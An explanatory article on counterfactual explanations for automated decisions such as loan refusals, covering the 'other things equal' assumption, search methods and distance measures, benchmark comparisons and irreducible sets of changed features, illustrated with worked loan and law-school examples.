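# Counterfactual explanations and the "other things equal" assumption: when a changed outcome can be attributed to the changed features

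## What a counterfactual explanation says and what it assumes

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have had to differ for an automated system to reach a different decision about them. A bank that refuses a loan might tell the applicant, "If your salary had been $100,000, you would have got the loan." Such explanations are attractive largely because the applicant can learn something about the decision without having to learn how the system works inside. They belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people.

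Readers of the bank's sentence will attribute the new outcome to the salary. That is justified only if nothing else that affects the outcome changed along with the salary, and the sentence leaves open which other things must stay the same.

### The standard form and its aims

*Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) lists four ingredients of a counterfactual explanation: a dataset, the case to be explained, a prediction model and, for a yes-or-no decision, a threshold. A feature is one of the model's inputs, such as salary or age. The model turns a person's features into a score, and the threshold is the score at which a refusal becomes an approval. The counterfactual is a copy of the original case with some features altered, and its score falls on the other side of the threshold. The paper defines the explanation as the complete set of features on which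 the two cases differ, so a letter that mentions the salary but omits a second altered feature gives only part of the explanation.

Beyond this core, the field has no single definition of a counterfactual explanation, as *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes. The paper also proves that some desirable properties are incompatible, so no method can have them all. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) gives a typical list of such properties: the changes should flip the decision (researchers then call the explanation valid), they should be few and small, the altered values should be realistic, and the person should be able to make the changes. Only validity is part of the literal meaning of "you would have got the loan", so an explanation can lack the other properties and still be true.

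Counterfactual explanations first appeared in work on documents. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) recounts how David Martens and Foster Provost explained why a model had labelled a website as adult content by finding the words whose removal would have changed the label. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) applied the approach to tables of personal data, as part of an argument about what people affected by automated decisions should receive under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. Their general form is roughly this: the system returned this score because certain variables had these values; if those variables had had other values, and "all other variables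 had remained constant", it would have returned a different score. The condition that the other variables stay constant is part of this definition, but their sentence about the loan leaves it out.

The definition borrows two ideas from philosophy. The first comes from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers ask whether a person would still believe something if a given fact were different. Wachter and colleagues treat the fact on which a belief depends as an explanation of the belief, even if the dependence is foolish. If someone trusts a stranger because the stranger is a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust, whatever the stranger's real character. Applied to a credit model, this kind of explanation describes what the model's output depends on, which need not be what makes people repay loans. Shmueli and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that the model has learned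 correlations from its training data and that these are not guaranteed to match causes in the world.

Wachter and colleagues also borrow the "closest possible world" from the philosopher David Lewis. They use it to mean the smallest change that yields the desired outcome, which they look for with an optimiser that penalises distance from the original data. They add that several different nearby worlds may help a person more than the nearest one alone.

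Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help a person understand why the system reached its decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them what they could change to get a better result in future, "based on the current decision-making model". To understand the decision, it is enough to know how the model would have scored a different file. Contesting it also involves checking whether the file is accurate. An applicant who earns £45,000 and reads that £45,000 would have sufficed has found an error. Suspected discrimination is harder to settle this way. A counterfactual that changes the applicant's race shows that the decision depended on race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that one that leaves race the same does not rule this out, because a single counterfactual shows only some of the things on which a decision depends.

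When a counterfactual explanation is meant to guide future behaviour, the person has to change their actual circumstances rather than the values in a file. Researchers call the ability to reverse an unfavourable decision by one's own actions *recourse*. The assumption that other variables stay the same first became a problem in work on recourse.

### One loan rule, two readings

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A lender adds an applicant's annual salary to five times their bank balance and grants the loan when the total reaches $225,000:

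salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. Salary plus five times the balance comes to $200,000, which is $25,000 short of the required total. The applicant could reach it with a salary of $100,000 and the same balance, or with a balance of $30,000 and the same salary, since each extra dollar in the bank adds five dollars to the total.

The sentence "If your salary had been $85,000, you would have got the loan" is false if the balance stays at $25,000, because the total is then only $210,000. But Karimi and colleagues place the applicant in a world where people who are looking for a home save 30% of their salary. There, an extra $10,000 of pay adds $3,000 to the balance. The balance becomes $28,000, which counts for $140,000, and the total comes to exactly $225,000, so the sentence is true.

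| Case | Salary | Balance | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things were | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 | Refusal |
| Higher salary, same balance | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 | Approval |
| Same salary, higher balance | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 | Approval |
| $85,000, same balance | $85,000 | $25,000 | $210,000 | Refusal |
| $85,000, saving 30% of the raise | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 | Approval |

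The last two rows have the same applicant, model and wording, but different readings of "if". On the *ceteris paribus* reading ("other things equal"), everything the statement does not name stays the same. On the *mutatis mutandis* reading ("with the necessary changes made"), the named change also alters whatever depends on it.

If the applicant saves a share *s* of any raise, a raise of *r* dollars adds *r* + 5*sr* to the total, so the raise they need is $25,000 / (1 + 5*s*). With *s* at 30% that is $10,000, with *s* at 10% it is about $16,700, and with *s* at zero it is $25,000, which is the ceteris paribus answer. Holding the balance fixed therefore amounts to assuming that the applicant saves none of the raise, which may be true of some people. The mutatis mutandis answer is only as accurate as the figure for *s*, and it also holds some things fixed. 30% of the old salary is $22,500,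 so $2,500 of the original balance came from somewhere else, and the calculation assumes that amount doesn't change.

The choice of reading does not matter for the sentence about a $30,000 balance, because in this example money in the bank does not raise anyone's salary. The readings differ only when the named feature affects other features that the model uses. Karimi and colleagues find that a person can turn a fixed-feature explanation directly into action only if the features do not influence one another or the person actively keeps the others from changing.

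It would be tempting to conclude that mutatis mutandis is simply the better reading, since it asks for a smaller raise. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, reworks the same loan and resists this. An applicant who hears "$85,000" may conclude that savings no longer matter and spend some of them, and then the loan falls through. Beckers's remedy is to state two further things with the explanation: which features it holds at their actual values, and which it leaves to develop as they otherwise would. These are easy to confuse. Holding the balance at $25,000 takes some doing, because the extra pay has to go elsewhere; leaving the balance alone means letting it grow to $28,000. (Beckers also requires the total to exceed $225,000, where Karimi and colleagues let it reach that figure, so on Beckers's version the applicant at exactly $85,000 would just miss.)

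### Which facts may stay fixed

The dispute over $85,000 is an instance of a problem that philosophers have worked on since the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) presents it through Nelson Goodman's example of a match. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of a dry match in an ordinary room, but it relies on oxygen, a lack of wind, enough friction, and other conditions with no obvious end. The other facts cannot all stay the same, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman suggested keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with the striking. Logical consistency is too weak a test of that, since there is no contradiction in striking a match that fails to light. One could instead define the cotenable facts as those that would still have held if someone had struck the match, but Goodman saw that this definition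 is circular, because it uses one counterfactual to explain another.

The same is true of the bank balance. A person can earn $85,000 and have $25,000 in the bank, but whether this applicant *would* have had $25,000 at that income is a second counterfactual, and we need to answer it before we can judge the first.

Lewis's solution relies on resemblance. Arregui's survey *Counterfactuals* (2025) begins with his first example, that kangaroos without tails would topple over. For Lewis, this means that they topple over in any state of affairs in which they have no tails and which otherwise resembles ours as much as the missing tails permit. But it can be unclear which state of affairs resembles ours most. In the loan case, the applicant has a balance of $25,000 and saves 30% of their pay. If the salary rises to $85,000 and the other $2,500 of the balance stays the same, these two facts cannot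 both remain true. The idea of closeness does not determine whether a world with the same balance and a different saving habit is closer to ours than a world with the same habit and a different balance. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers have long debated how to measure distance between worlds without reaching a consensus.

Most theorists now look to context for help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two sentences from W. V. Quine, one saying that if Caesar had been in command during the Korean War he would have used the atom bomb, and the other that he would have used catapults. The first sounds right in a conversation about his brutality and the second in a conversation about his choice of weapons. A refusal letter provides very little of the background that a conversation does, so its writer has to include it.

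Goodman also noticed that adding to a supposition can change the result, which limits how far an applicant can rely on such a letter. A match that would have lit if struck would not have lit if struck in a room without oxygen. Similarly, a salary of $100,000 gets the applicant the loan, but not if the applicant also withdraws $5,000, because the total then drops back to $200,000. A true counterfactual explanation therefore does not guarantee that the change it names will be enough if other things change too.

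### Three things that can be held equal

For an automated decision, "other things equal" can mean holding fixed the model's other inputs, the other facts of the person's life, or the decision rule and its surrounding circumstances over time. Someone who has checked only one of these can easily believe they have checked all three.

In the standard form of Wachter and colleagues, the "other things equal" assumption covers the model's other inputs. To check it, one lists every feature on which the original and altered inputs differ, then runs the model on a version in which only the named features differ from the original. This takes access to the model and the data, but no knowledge of the world. Someone who skips this check can get even the direction of an effect wrong. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that when several features move together, a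 model's output may fall as one feature rises, although it would have risen with the others held constant. Under the loan rule, for example, if the salary goes up by $10,000 while the balance goes down by $3,000, the total falls from $200,000 to $195,000. Someone who looked only at the salary would think that the raise had hurt the application.

Running the model cannot show what would happen to the other facts of a person's life. The loan rule gives a total for an income of $85,000 with savings of $25,000 and another for the same income with savings of $28,000, but it doesn't show which pair this applicant would end up with. Savings can change with pay, and Karimi and colleagues observe that finding better-paid work can alter income and length of employment at once. A counterfactual can also depend on a fact it doesn't mention. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) gives the example of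 a counterfactual that assumes the speaker has no conviction for fraud and is false if there is one. Checking whether such other facts would stay the same requires evidence about how the person's circumstances are related. Karimi and colleagues represent these relationships as a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature arises from other features and from unobserved factors.

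Wachter and colleagues knew that they were treating variables as independent, and defended the choice. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to explain to a lay audience, and that it is sensible to treat mistakes as independent of one another if the purpose is to let someone audit their data for mistakes. This defence works for auditing, because a typing error in the salary field does not change the person's bank balance. But a real raise may well increase that balance, so the assumption of independence can give the wrong figure to a person who wants to know what to change.

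The explanation concerns a past decision under the rule in force at the time, but a new application will be judged by whatever rule is in force then. Suppose the lender has since moved its threshold to $230,000. An applicant who has reached $85,000 and $28,000, as the explanation required, is refused again. Karimi and colleagues treat "what would have happened" and "what will happen" as the same question only on the assumption that the laws governing the world stay the same. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, include among the easily overlooked assumptions that the model is stable over time and that a change in a feature clearly corresponds to some real-world action. Checking for stability partly means finding out when the model made the decision, when the person expects to reapply, and whether the lender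 plans to retrain the model or move the threshold before then. Someone who wants only to understand or contest the old decision can skip this check, because the relevant rule is the one the lender used at the time.

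## Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision

To write "if your salary had been $100,000, you would have got the loan", someone first has to find the $100,000 figure. Subtraction is enough for the loan rule in the previous section. It won't work for a neural network or a collection of several hundred decision trees, so a computer has to search for an altered file that the model would approve and that differs as little as possible from the original. The explanation lists the features that the search changed. The search settings therefore matter when judging the explanation, especially how the difference between files is measured, but the explanation usually omits them.

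### Setting up the search

Training a model means adjusting its internal weights until its scores fit the data. Wachter and colleagues reverse the roles: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. They choose a target score *y′*, such as the approval threshold, and look for the input *x′* that minimises

λ · (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the original file, *f*(*x′*) is the model's score for the altered file, and *d* is the distance between the two files. The first term grows as the score moves away from the target, and the second grows as the altered file moves away from the original. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts. When λ is small, the minimum lies near the original file and the score falls well short of the target. The method therefore solves for *x′* repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough.

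Under the loan rule, the applicant's total is $25,000 below the threshold, and each extra dollar in the bank adds $5 to the total. If distance is the number of dollars changed, the search raises only the bank balance and stops with the total still 1/(10λ) dollars short. With λ at 0.0001, it proposes a balance of $29,800, which leaves the total $1,000 short. With λ at 0.01, it proposes $29,998, which leaves the total $10 short. Raising λ shrinks the gap but never closes it, so a letter promising approval at $29,998 would be false. Whoever produces the explanation should round the balance up enough to cross the threshold and run the revised file through the model again.

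Setting λ very high from the start makes the objective hard to optimise. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, explains that this turns the objective into a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary, which optimisers handle badly. Russell, one of three researchers who proposed the original method, drops λ and instead minimises the distance under the hard constraint that the model gives the desired answer. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, use the same form to describe more than 50 technical papers in a unified way.

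When the model is a neural network, the objective can have many local minima, and an optimiser may settle in any of them. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random positions and keep the best result. This makes a poor answer less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the search finds the smallest change.

### When is a change small?

To compare a change in salary with a change in age, the search needs a common unit. Wachter and colleagues divide each feature's change by its median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

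*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how much a feature typically varies. Suppose five people earn $50,000, $60,000, $75,000, $90,000 and $400,000. The median salary is $75,000, and the distances from it are $25,000, $15,000, $0, $15,000 and $325,000. The median of those distances, $15,000, is the MAD. It would be the same if the top salary were $4 million, whereas the standard deviation, about $133,000 here, would be much larger. Dividing each feature's change by its MAD makes a change of a given size count for less in a feature that varies a lot from person to person than in one that hardly varies.

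Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce explanations that change few features. In the loan example, a dollar of balance closes $5 of the shortfall and a dollar of salary closes $1. If every dollar of change adds the same amount to the total, the smallest total comes from changing only the balance, with $5,000 more in the bank and no raise. Adding up *squared* differences gives another answer. Each further dollar of change to a feature then adds more to the total than the last, while the first dollar of change to an untouched feature adds almost nothing. The minimum therefore changes every feature that helps at all, with $4,808 more in the bank and a raise of $962. This is a minor nuisance with two features, but with forty the explanation would be a list of forty small adjustments.

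The weights can change which feature appears in the explanation. Suppose the MAD is $15,000 for salaries and $2,000 for balances. A $25,000 raise then has a length of 1.67 and a $5,000 deposit has a length of 2.5, so the search returns the raise. If the MAD of balances is $4,000 instead, the deposit's length falls to 1.25 and the search returns the deposit. Both explanations are true of the same applicant under the same lending rule, and they differ only because the other customers' balances differ.

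There is no agreed way to choose how to measure the size of a change. The law offers no formal guidance, according to a legal analysis that Karimi and colleagues quote in their survey. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* divides existing methods into those that minimise the set of changed features and those that minimise the overall distance and accept more changes. The two kinds can give different answers whenever either one large change or two small ones would reverse the decision. The survey also describes a compromise, a weighted combination of the number of changes, their total size and the largest single change.

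The MAD formula also fails for yes/no features. At least half of the people share the more common value, so the median deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. Russell uses a rescaled standard deviation for these features instead. Race, which is one of them, had already caused problems in the original paper's main example.

### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues used a dataset that fairness researchers often study because models trained on it show bias against black students. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each to predict a law student's average first-year grade from three features: race, grade-point average (GPA) before law school, and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. For five students, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict a score of 0, which stands for an average grade. Students 1 and 2 had above-average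 predictions, so their counterfactuals describe changes that would lower the predicted grade.

The search used three distances: plain squared differences, squared differences divided by each feature's standard deviation, and absolute differences divided by the MAD. Each cell below gives GPA, LSAT score and race. The dataset codes white as 0 and black as 1. The "race free" column keeps the numbers the search produced.

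| Student | Original | Plain squares, race free | Plain squares, race 0 or 1 | Scaled squares, race 0 or 1 | Absolute ÷ MAD, race 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1, 39.0, white | 3.0, 39.0, 0.3 | 1.5, 38.4, white | 3.0, 34.0, white | 3.1, 34.0, white |
| 2 | 3.7, 48.0, white | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | −1.6, 45.9, white | 3.5, 33.1, white | 3.7, 32.4, white |
| 3 | 3.3, 28.0, black | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.4, 33.4, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
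| 4 | 2.4, 28.5, black | 2.6, 28.6, −0.4 | 4.8, 29.4, white | 2.6, 35.7, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |
| 5 | 2.7, 18.3, white | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 | 8.4, 20.6, white | 2.9, 34.1, white | 2.7, 34.9, white |

When race could take any value, the search gave the students races of 0.3, 0.9 and −0.4, which are meaningless. Limiting race to values between 0 and 1 would have ruled out negative numbers but not fractions. Instead, the search was run twice for each student, once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and the nearer result was kept.

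That fixed the problem with race but exposed another. GPA covers a much narrower range of numbers than the LSAT, so a large change in GPA adds little to an unscaled sum of squared differences, and the search proposed GPAs of −1.6 and 8.4. Scaling the differences brought the GPAs back to normal values, though they still changed slightly. Using absolute differences left GPA unchanged for all five students, as expected from the argument about them.

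Student 1 therefore gets two different explanations from the same network. With plain squared distance, nearly all of the change is a much lower GPA. With the MAD distance, the GPA stays the same and a five-point drop on the LSAT is enough. Neither explanation shows that the feature it changes little or not at all was unimportant.

In every version that restricted race to 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white. The text for student 3 begins "If your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'". This showed that the network's predictions depended on race, although a separate test is needed to tell whether that student needed both changes. The white students' counterfactuals did not change race, so someone who had seen only those could have missed the bias.

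Russell later showed how easily that could happen. Only 6% of the people in the dataset identified as black, so the distance measure heavily penalized any change to race, and for white students a change in LSAT score always counted as a smaller change. Russell repeated the exercise with a simpler logistic regression model and asked for several different answers per student. For students 1 and 2, one answer was that they would have been below average if they had been black with the same grades and LSAT score. These answers are cleaner evidence of bias than the original counterfactuals for the black students, because only race changes.

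### Restricting the answer

Most later work keeps the basic search but limits what it may return, and the most common limit is on which features may change. Karimi and colleagues distinguish features a person can act on, such as a bank balance, from those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score, and those that never change, such as a birthplace. Some features, such as age, can change in only one direction. These limits make sense when the explanation is meant as advice, but they are a mistake when the purpose is to look for discrimination. If race had been held fixed, the law-school search would have returned target LSAT scores for the two black students without revealing the bias.

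A second kind of limit requires the altered file to be realistic. At a minimum, each value has to be one that the feature can take. In a credit dataset that Russell used, the feature "months since most recent delinquency" holds either a number of months or a code such as −9, meaning that no record exists. Modellers split such a feature into several columns, but a search that ignores how the columns are related can then switch on contradictory ones at once. Russell's constraints prevent this by allowing exactly one state at a time.

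A file can also contain only permissible values and still describe no real person. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, give an example from credit data with three separate counts of late payments: 30–59 days late, 60–89 days late, and 90 days or more. People whom the model correctly approves mostly pay on time, so all three counts are low. A method that looked for the smallest change often left the counts alone or altered only some of them. The alternative is to accept only answers that resemble real people in the data. Pawelczyk et al. prove that such answers require at least as large a change as the unrestricted minimum, because restricting the options can't make the smallest change smaller. But these answers more often still reversed the decision under a different model.

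Realism matters more as inputs get more complex. Wachter and colleagues point out that their search is mathematically the same as the one that produces adversarial perturbations, tiny alterations that make an image classifier mislabel a picture. A person can barely see the difference, but the altered image seems to lie slightly outside the range of real ones. They conclude that finding a *possible* world matters at least as much as finding a close one. The problem is hard to detect from a classifier's accuracy. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) compared two classifiers of handwritten digits whose accuracy differed by one percentage point. Searching within a fixed distance in the models' internal representation of the images flipped the prediction 65 percentage points more often for one than for the other. They also found that some flips ended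 in regions with little data nearby.

Requiring an altered file to resemble those of real people makes it harder to hold other things equal. Features in real data are correlated, so a realistic altered file will often differ from the original in several features. The explanation can still be sound, but only if it names every feature that changed.

The remaining common addition is diversity, which means offering several counterfactuals instead of one. Russell finds the nearest counterfactual, forbids the changes it made, and searches again. In the credit data, one applicant's list began with a counterfactual that changed two features and ended with one that changed more than ten. Another would reverse the decision with a single change, raising the average account age from 78 months to 298, but an applicant who simply waited would need more than 18 years to reach it. Diversity also conflicts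 with realism. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) reports that realistic counterfactuals are often less varied, especially when strong relationships between the features leave few ways to change them.

### Exact solvers and heuristics

For many kinds of model, including neural networks and large collections of trees, finding the smallest change is NP-hard, as Karimi and colleagues note in their survey, so no known method is fast in every case. Methods that follow the slope of the model's score are quick, but they need a smooth model and can stop at a poor solution. An outsider can run a heuristic search, which only requires submitting files and reading the decisions, but it can't certify that its answer is the smallest. Exact solvers can certify this if they have full access to the model.

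*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which heuristics overshot the necessary change by a factor of more than ten. If a raise of $5,000 would have been enough for approval, a letter that says $50,000 is still valid in the narrow sense that a raise of that size would also produce approval. But readers will take the figure as the amount they were short by, and the paper warns that such errors can burden some people much more than others.

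Their solver works on collections of decision trees, which remain among the best models for tabular data. A tree only tests whether a feature lies above or below certain cut-offs, so all salaries between two neighbouring cut-offs have the same effect on the model's output. The solver treats each interval as a single option, which reduces an infinite search to a finite one. On ten datasets, with 100 trees, it typically took between 1 and 12 seconds to find the smallest change and prove that no smaller one would work.

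Khouna and colleagues then checked these smallest changes with an outlier detector, set to flag the most unusual 10% of the training data. Between 18% and 96% of the answers passed as realistic, depending on the dataset. On the dataset with the 18% pass rate, the smallest change that reversed the decision usually made the file an outlier. When the researchers built the detector into the search as a condition, the typical time rose to between 9 and 43 seconds. All the answers then passed, which was guaranteed because the solver could return only files that this detector accepted.

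### How current methods compare

For years it was hard to tell which method worked best. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, notes that studies have used different data splits, models and definitions of the same measures, so a reported advantage may come from the set-up. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 methods under common conditions on four datasets, with up to 50 unfavourable predictions in each test. The table shows some of its results for a neural network that predicts credit default from 20 input columns. Lower is better in all columns of figures except the first.

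| Method | Decisions reversed | Columns changed | Distance from original | Distance from real data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 38 s |
| CoGS | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.5 s |
| Diverse Dist. | 100% | 6.5 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.7 s |
| CFVAE | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.7 s |
| DiCE | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 349 s |
| RBR | 100% | 20.0 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 239 s |

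Ahmed and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall, and the table supports this. CoGS changes only one or two columns, but its counterfactuals are fairly far from real cases. CFVAE, which searches within a learned summary of the data, produces counterfactuals very close to real cases but changes more than half of the columns. DiCE, which is designed to offer several answers, is the slowest of the six.

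The original method finds the smallest changes in the table, but it fails to reverse three in ten decisions. On a simple linear model, it reversed all of them. Its average distance may also understate the size of change usually needed. The benchmark gives no distance for a method that never succeeded, so the averages appear to cover only successes, which may be the easy cases.

This method also changed nearly eight columns, which is surprising because absolute differences are supposed to keep changes few. A likely reason is that step-by-step optimisers seldom bring a change to exactly zero, so features that should stay fixed change slightly. A writer who leaves those small changes out of the explanation needs to check that the decision still flips without them.

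RBR changed all 20 columns, which may be a more serious problem because the benchmark's description of the data requires sex and age group to stay fixed. If that description is correct, RBR broke the rule. In the benchmark's criminal-justice data, several methods likewise changed all seven columns, although the description fixes age group, race and sex. (The paper is inconsistent on this, since its discussion of the results calls all seven changeable.) Declaring a feature fixed evidently doesn't guarantee that the software will leave it unchanged. A few lines of code can compare the two files column by column and show whether it did.

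### Treating features as independent

None of these distances contains information about how one feature affects another, so the search treats the features as independent, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. In their second example, they trained a network to predict the risk of diabetes among women of Pima heritage. According to one explanation, a woman's risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3 and everything else, including her blood glucose, had stayed the same. But the body releases insulin in response to glucose, so it is doubtful that her insulin could change in this way without her glucose changing too.

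Wachter and colleagues' defence, that the method suits a person checking a file for mistakes, can be made mathematically precise. Suppose the recorded values differ from the true ones by independent random errors that follow a Laplace distribution, so that the probability of an error of size *e* is proportional to exp(−|*e*|/*b*), where *b* is the typical size of an error in that feature. The probability of a whole set of errors is the product of these terms, so it falls as the sum of |*e*|/*b* over all the features rises. If *b* is proportional to the MAD, that sum is a constant multiple of their distance measure. The nearest counterfactual is then the most probable set of errors that would mean the person should have received the other decision, and an applicant can use it as a list of the entries to check first.

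This works well for independent slips, but the MAD measures how much people differ from one another, which need not match how badly clerks mistype. A missing digit in a salary is a huge error even when people's salaries are similar.

Wachter and colleagues also defend their approach on practical grounds, because causal models are hard to build and to explain. They wanted to show how far one can get with minimal assumptions. They accept that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model may help experts, such as doctors deciding which treatment would move a patient out of a high-risk group.

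## Testing which of the changed features made the difference

A search ends with an altered file that the model approves, and the explanation lists the features that differ from the original. The search shows only that all the changes together were enough for approval. Some of them may have had no effect or even counted against approval, though readers will naturally give each one some credit.

### What a flip proves

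If a model always gives the same decision for the same file, a new decision can be attributed to the changed features taken together. Whoever runs the model supplies every input, so every other feature keeps exactly its original value. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that a computer's decisions are easier to explain than natural events because one can change the input and observe the output.

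A review had found it unclear whether this amounts to causal understanding. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) tried to settle the question with a definition from the philosopher James Woodward. Roughly, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y while all the other variables under consideration stay fixed. Running the model on a file with one altered feature is an intervention of this kind, so a feature is a cause of the decision if changing it alone reverses the decision. When an explanation changes several features and none of them passes the test alone, Baron treats the whole group as a single variable, which does pass, and calls each member "part of a cause". On this view, a true counterfactual explanation always contains causal information.

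The argument works for the group, but a feature described as "part of a cause" may have made no difference, because the argument doesn't require the group to be as small as possible. Suppose an explanation changes an applicant's salary and phone number, and the model ignores phone numbers. Changing both reverses the decision, so the pair is a cause and the phone number counts as part of it. Excluding the phone number requires testing smaller groups.

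Baron also warns that the information may be incomplete. The law-school search missed the role of race for the white students because other changes were nearer, and a dishonest bank could design its distance measure so that this always happens. Baron therefore recommends that people who want to contest a decision get a second list, alongside the usual suggestions, of every feature and every group of features that could have reversed the decision.

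### Trying every subset

Suppose a lender approves applicants who have an income of at least $50,000 and either a debt of at most $10,000 or a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if the applicant doesn't. An applicant with an income of $45,000, a debt of $20,000 and no guarantor is told that they would have got the loan if their income had been $52,000, their debt had been $8,000 and they had had a guarantor. This is true, but it doesn't show which of the changes made the difference. Finding that out requires testing every combination of the three changes on the original application.

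| Changes made | Income | Debt | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 20 | No | Refusal |
| Income | 52 | 20 | No | Refusal |
| Debt | 45 | 8 | No | Refusal |
| Guarantor | 45 | 20 | Yes | Refusal |
| Income and debt | 52 | 8 | No | Approval |
| Income and guarantor | 52 | 20 | Yes | Approval |
| Debt and guarantor | 45 | 8 | Yes | Refusal |
| All three | 52 | 8 | Yes | Approval |

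A set of changes is *irreducible* if it reverses the decision and no smaller part of it does. The two irreducible sets here are income with debt and income with guarantor. Both include income, so the other changes can't reverse the decision without it. The lower debt and the guarantor are substitutes. A better explanation would be: "If your income had been 52, and you had had either a debt of 8 or a guarantor, you would have got the loan."

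Testing the features one at a time gives the wrong answer, whether the test starts from the original file or the altered one. No single change to the original file brings approval, which suggests that none of the three features mattered. In the altered file, undoing the income change loses the approval, while undoing either of the other changes does not. Someone might conclude that only income mattered and write "If your income had been 52, you would have got the loan", which is false because changing income alone does not bring approval.

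A named change can also move the score in the wrong direction. Suppose another lender computes a score, income minus twice the debt, and requires at least 20 points. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 10. The search returns an income of 38 and a debt of 8, which scores 22. "If your income had been 38 and your debt had been 8, you would have got the loan" is true, but it makes a lower income sound helpful. In fact, the lower debt adds 14 points and the lower income subtracts 2. Changing only the income gives 8 points and changing only the debt gives 24, so the only irreducible set is the debt by itself. A search that looks for realistic files could easily return such a pair if people with little debt in its data also tend to earn less.

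When each feature adds or subtracts its own amount, as in this score, an irreducible set can't contain a change that lowers the score. Undoing that change would raise the score, so the remaining changes would still be enough. When features interact, a change can raise the score in one combination and lower it in another, so the scores are worth checking as well as the decisions.

### Irreducible relative to which values?

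The irreducibility condition comes from work on documents by Martens and Provost, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues extend it to decisions in general. Let *C* be the decision system, *c* its decision on the original file, and *I′*(*E*) the file after the features in a set *E* have taken on replacement values. Then *E* is an explanation if

*C*(*I′*(*E*)) ≠ *c*, and *C*(*I′*(*E′*)) = *c* for every smaller set *E′* contained in *E*.

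They choose the replacement values in advance, such as each feature's population average, whereas the search in the previous section chooses the new values as it goes. The test works with either, but its result depends on the values. The applicant has 10 points and needs 20. With a replacement income of 44 and a replacement debt of 12, the score is 20 with both changes, 14 with only the income change and 16 with only the debt change, so both features belong in the explanation. If the replacement debt is 10 instead, changing the debt alone is enough. "You needed both" is therefore a claim about these particular amounts, and a larger change in one feature might have made the other unnecessary.

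Fernández-Loría and colleagues show how much this matters with data from Lending Club, a lending platform. They took 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest, trained a model to predict default from 12 features, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 23%. One refused applicant, who had asked for $28,000, had six irreducible sets when population averages were used as replacements. One set was the loan amount alone, which was $16,122 above average. The other five combined a below-average income with something else, such as a short credit history.

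The researchers then kept the same applicant and model but replaced the averages with the values they would expect for an approved applicant whose other features were the same. Compared with those values, the loan was only $123 too large, while the income was $32,568 too low, and income became the only explanation. They suggest that averages may suit a manager who asks why the system refused someone, but that a comparison with similar people who got their loans may be more useful to the applicant.

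The explanation that names only the loan amount also describes an unrealistic loan. At 13% over three years, the monthly instalment is about $940 on a loan of $28,000 and about $400 on an average loan of $11,878. The instalment is a separate input that the test did not change, so the file that the model approved combines the small loan with the large instalment. No lender would write such a loan, but the flip in the model's decision is still due to the loan amount.

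### Importance weights

Many explanations don't list sets of changes at all. They give each feature a number for its importance, and SHAP is one of the most popular methods for computing these numbers. It switches the features from one set of values to another in every possible order, notes how much the output moves at each switch, and averages each feature's effect over all the orders. (With many features it has to make do with a sample of the orders.)

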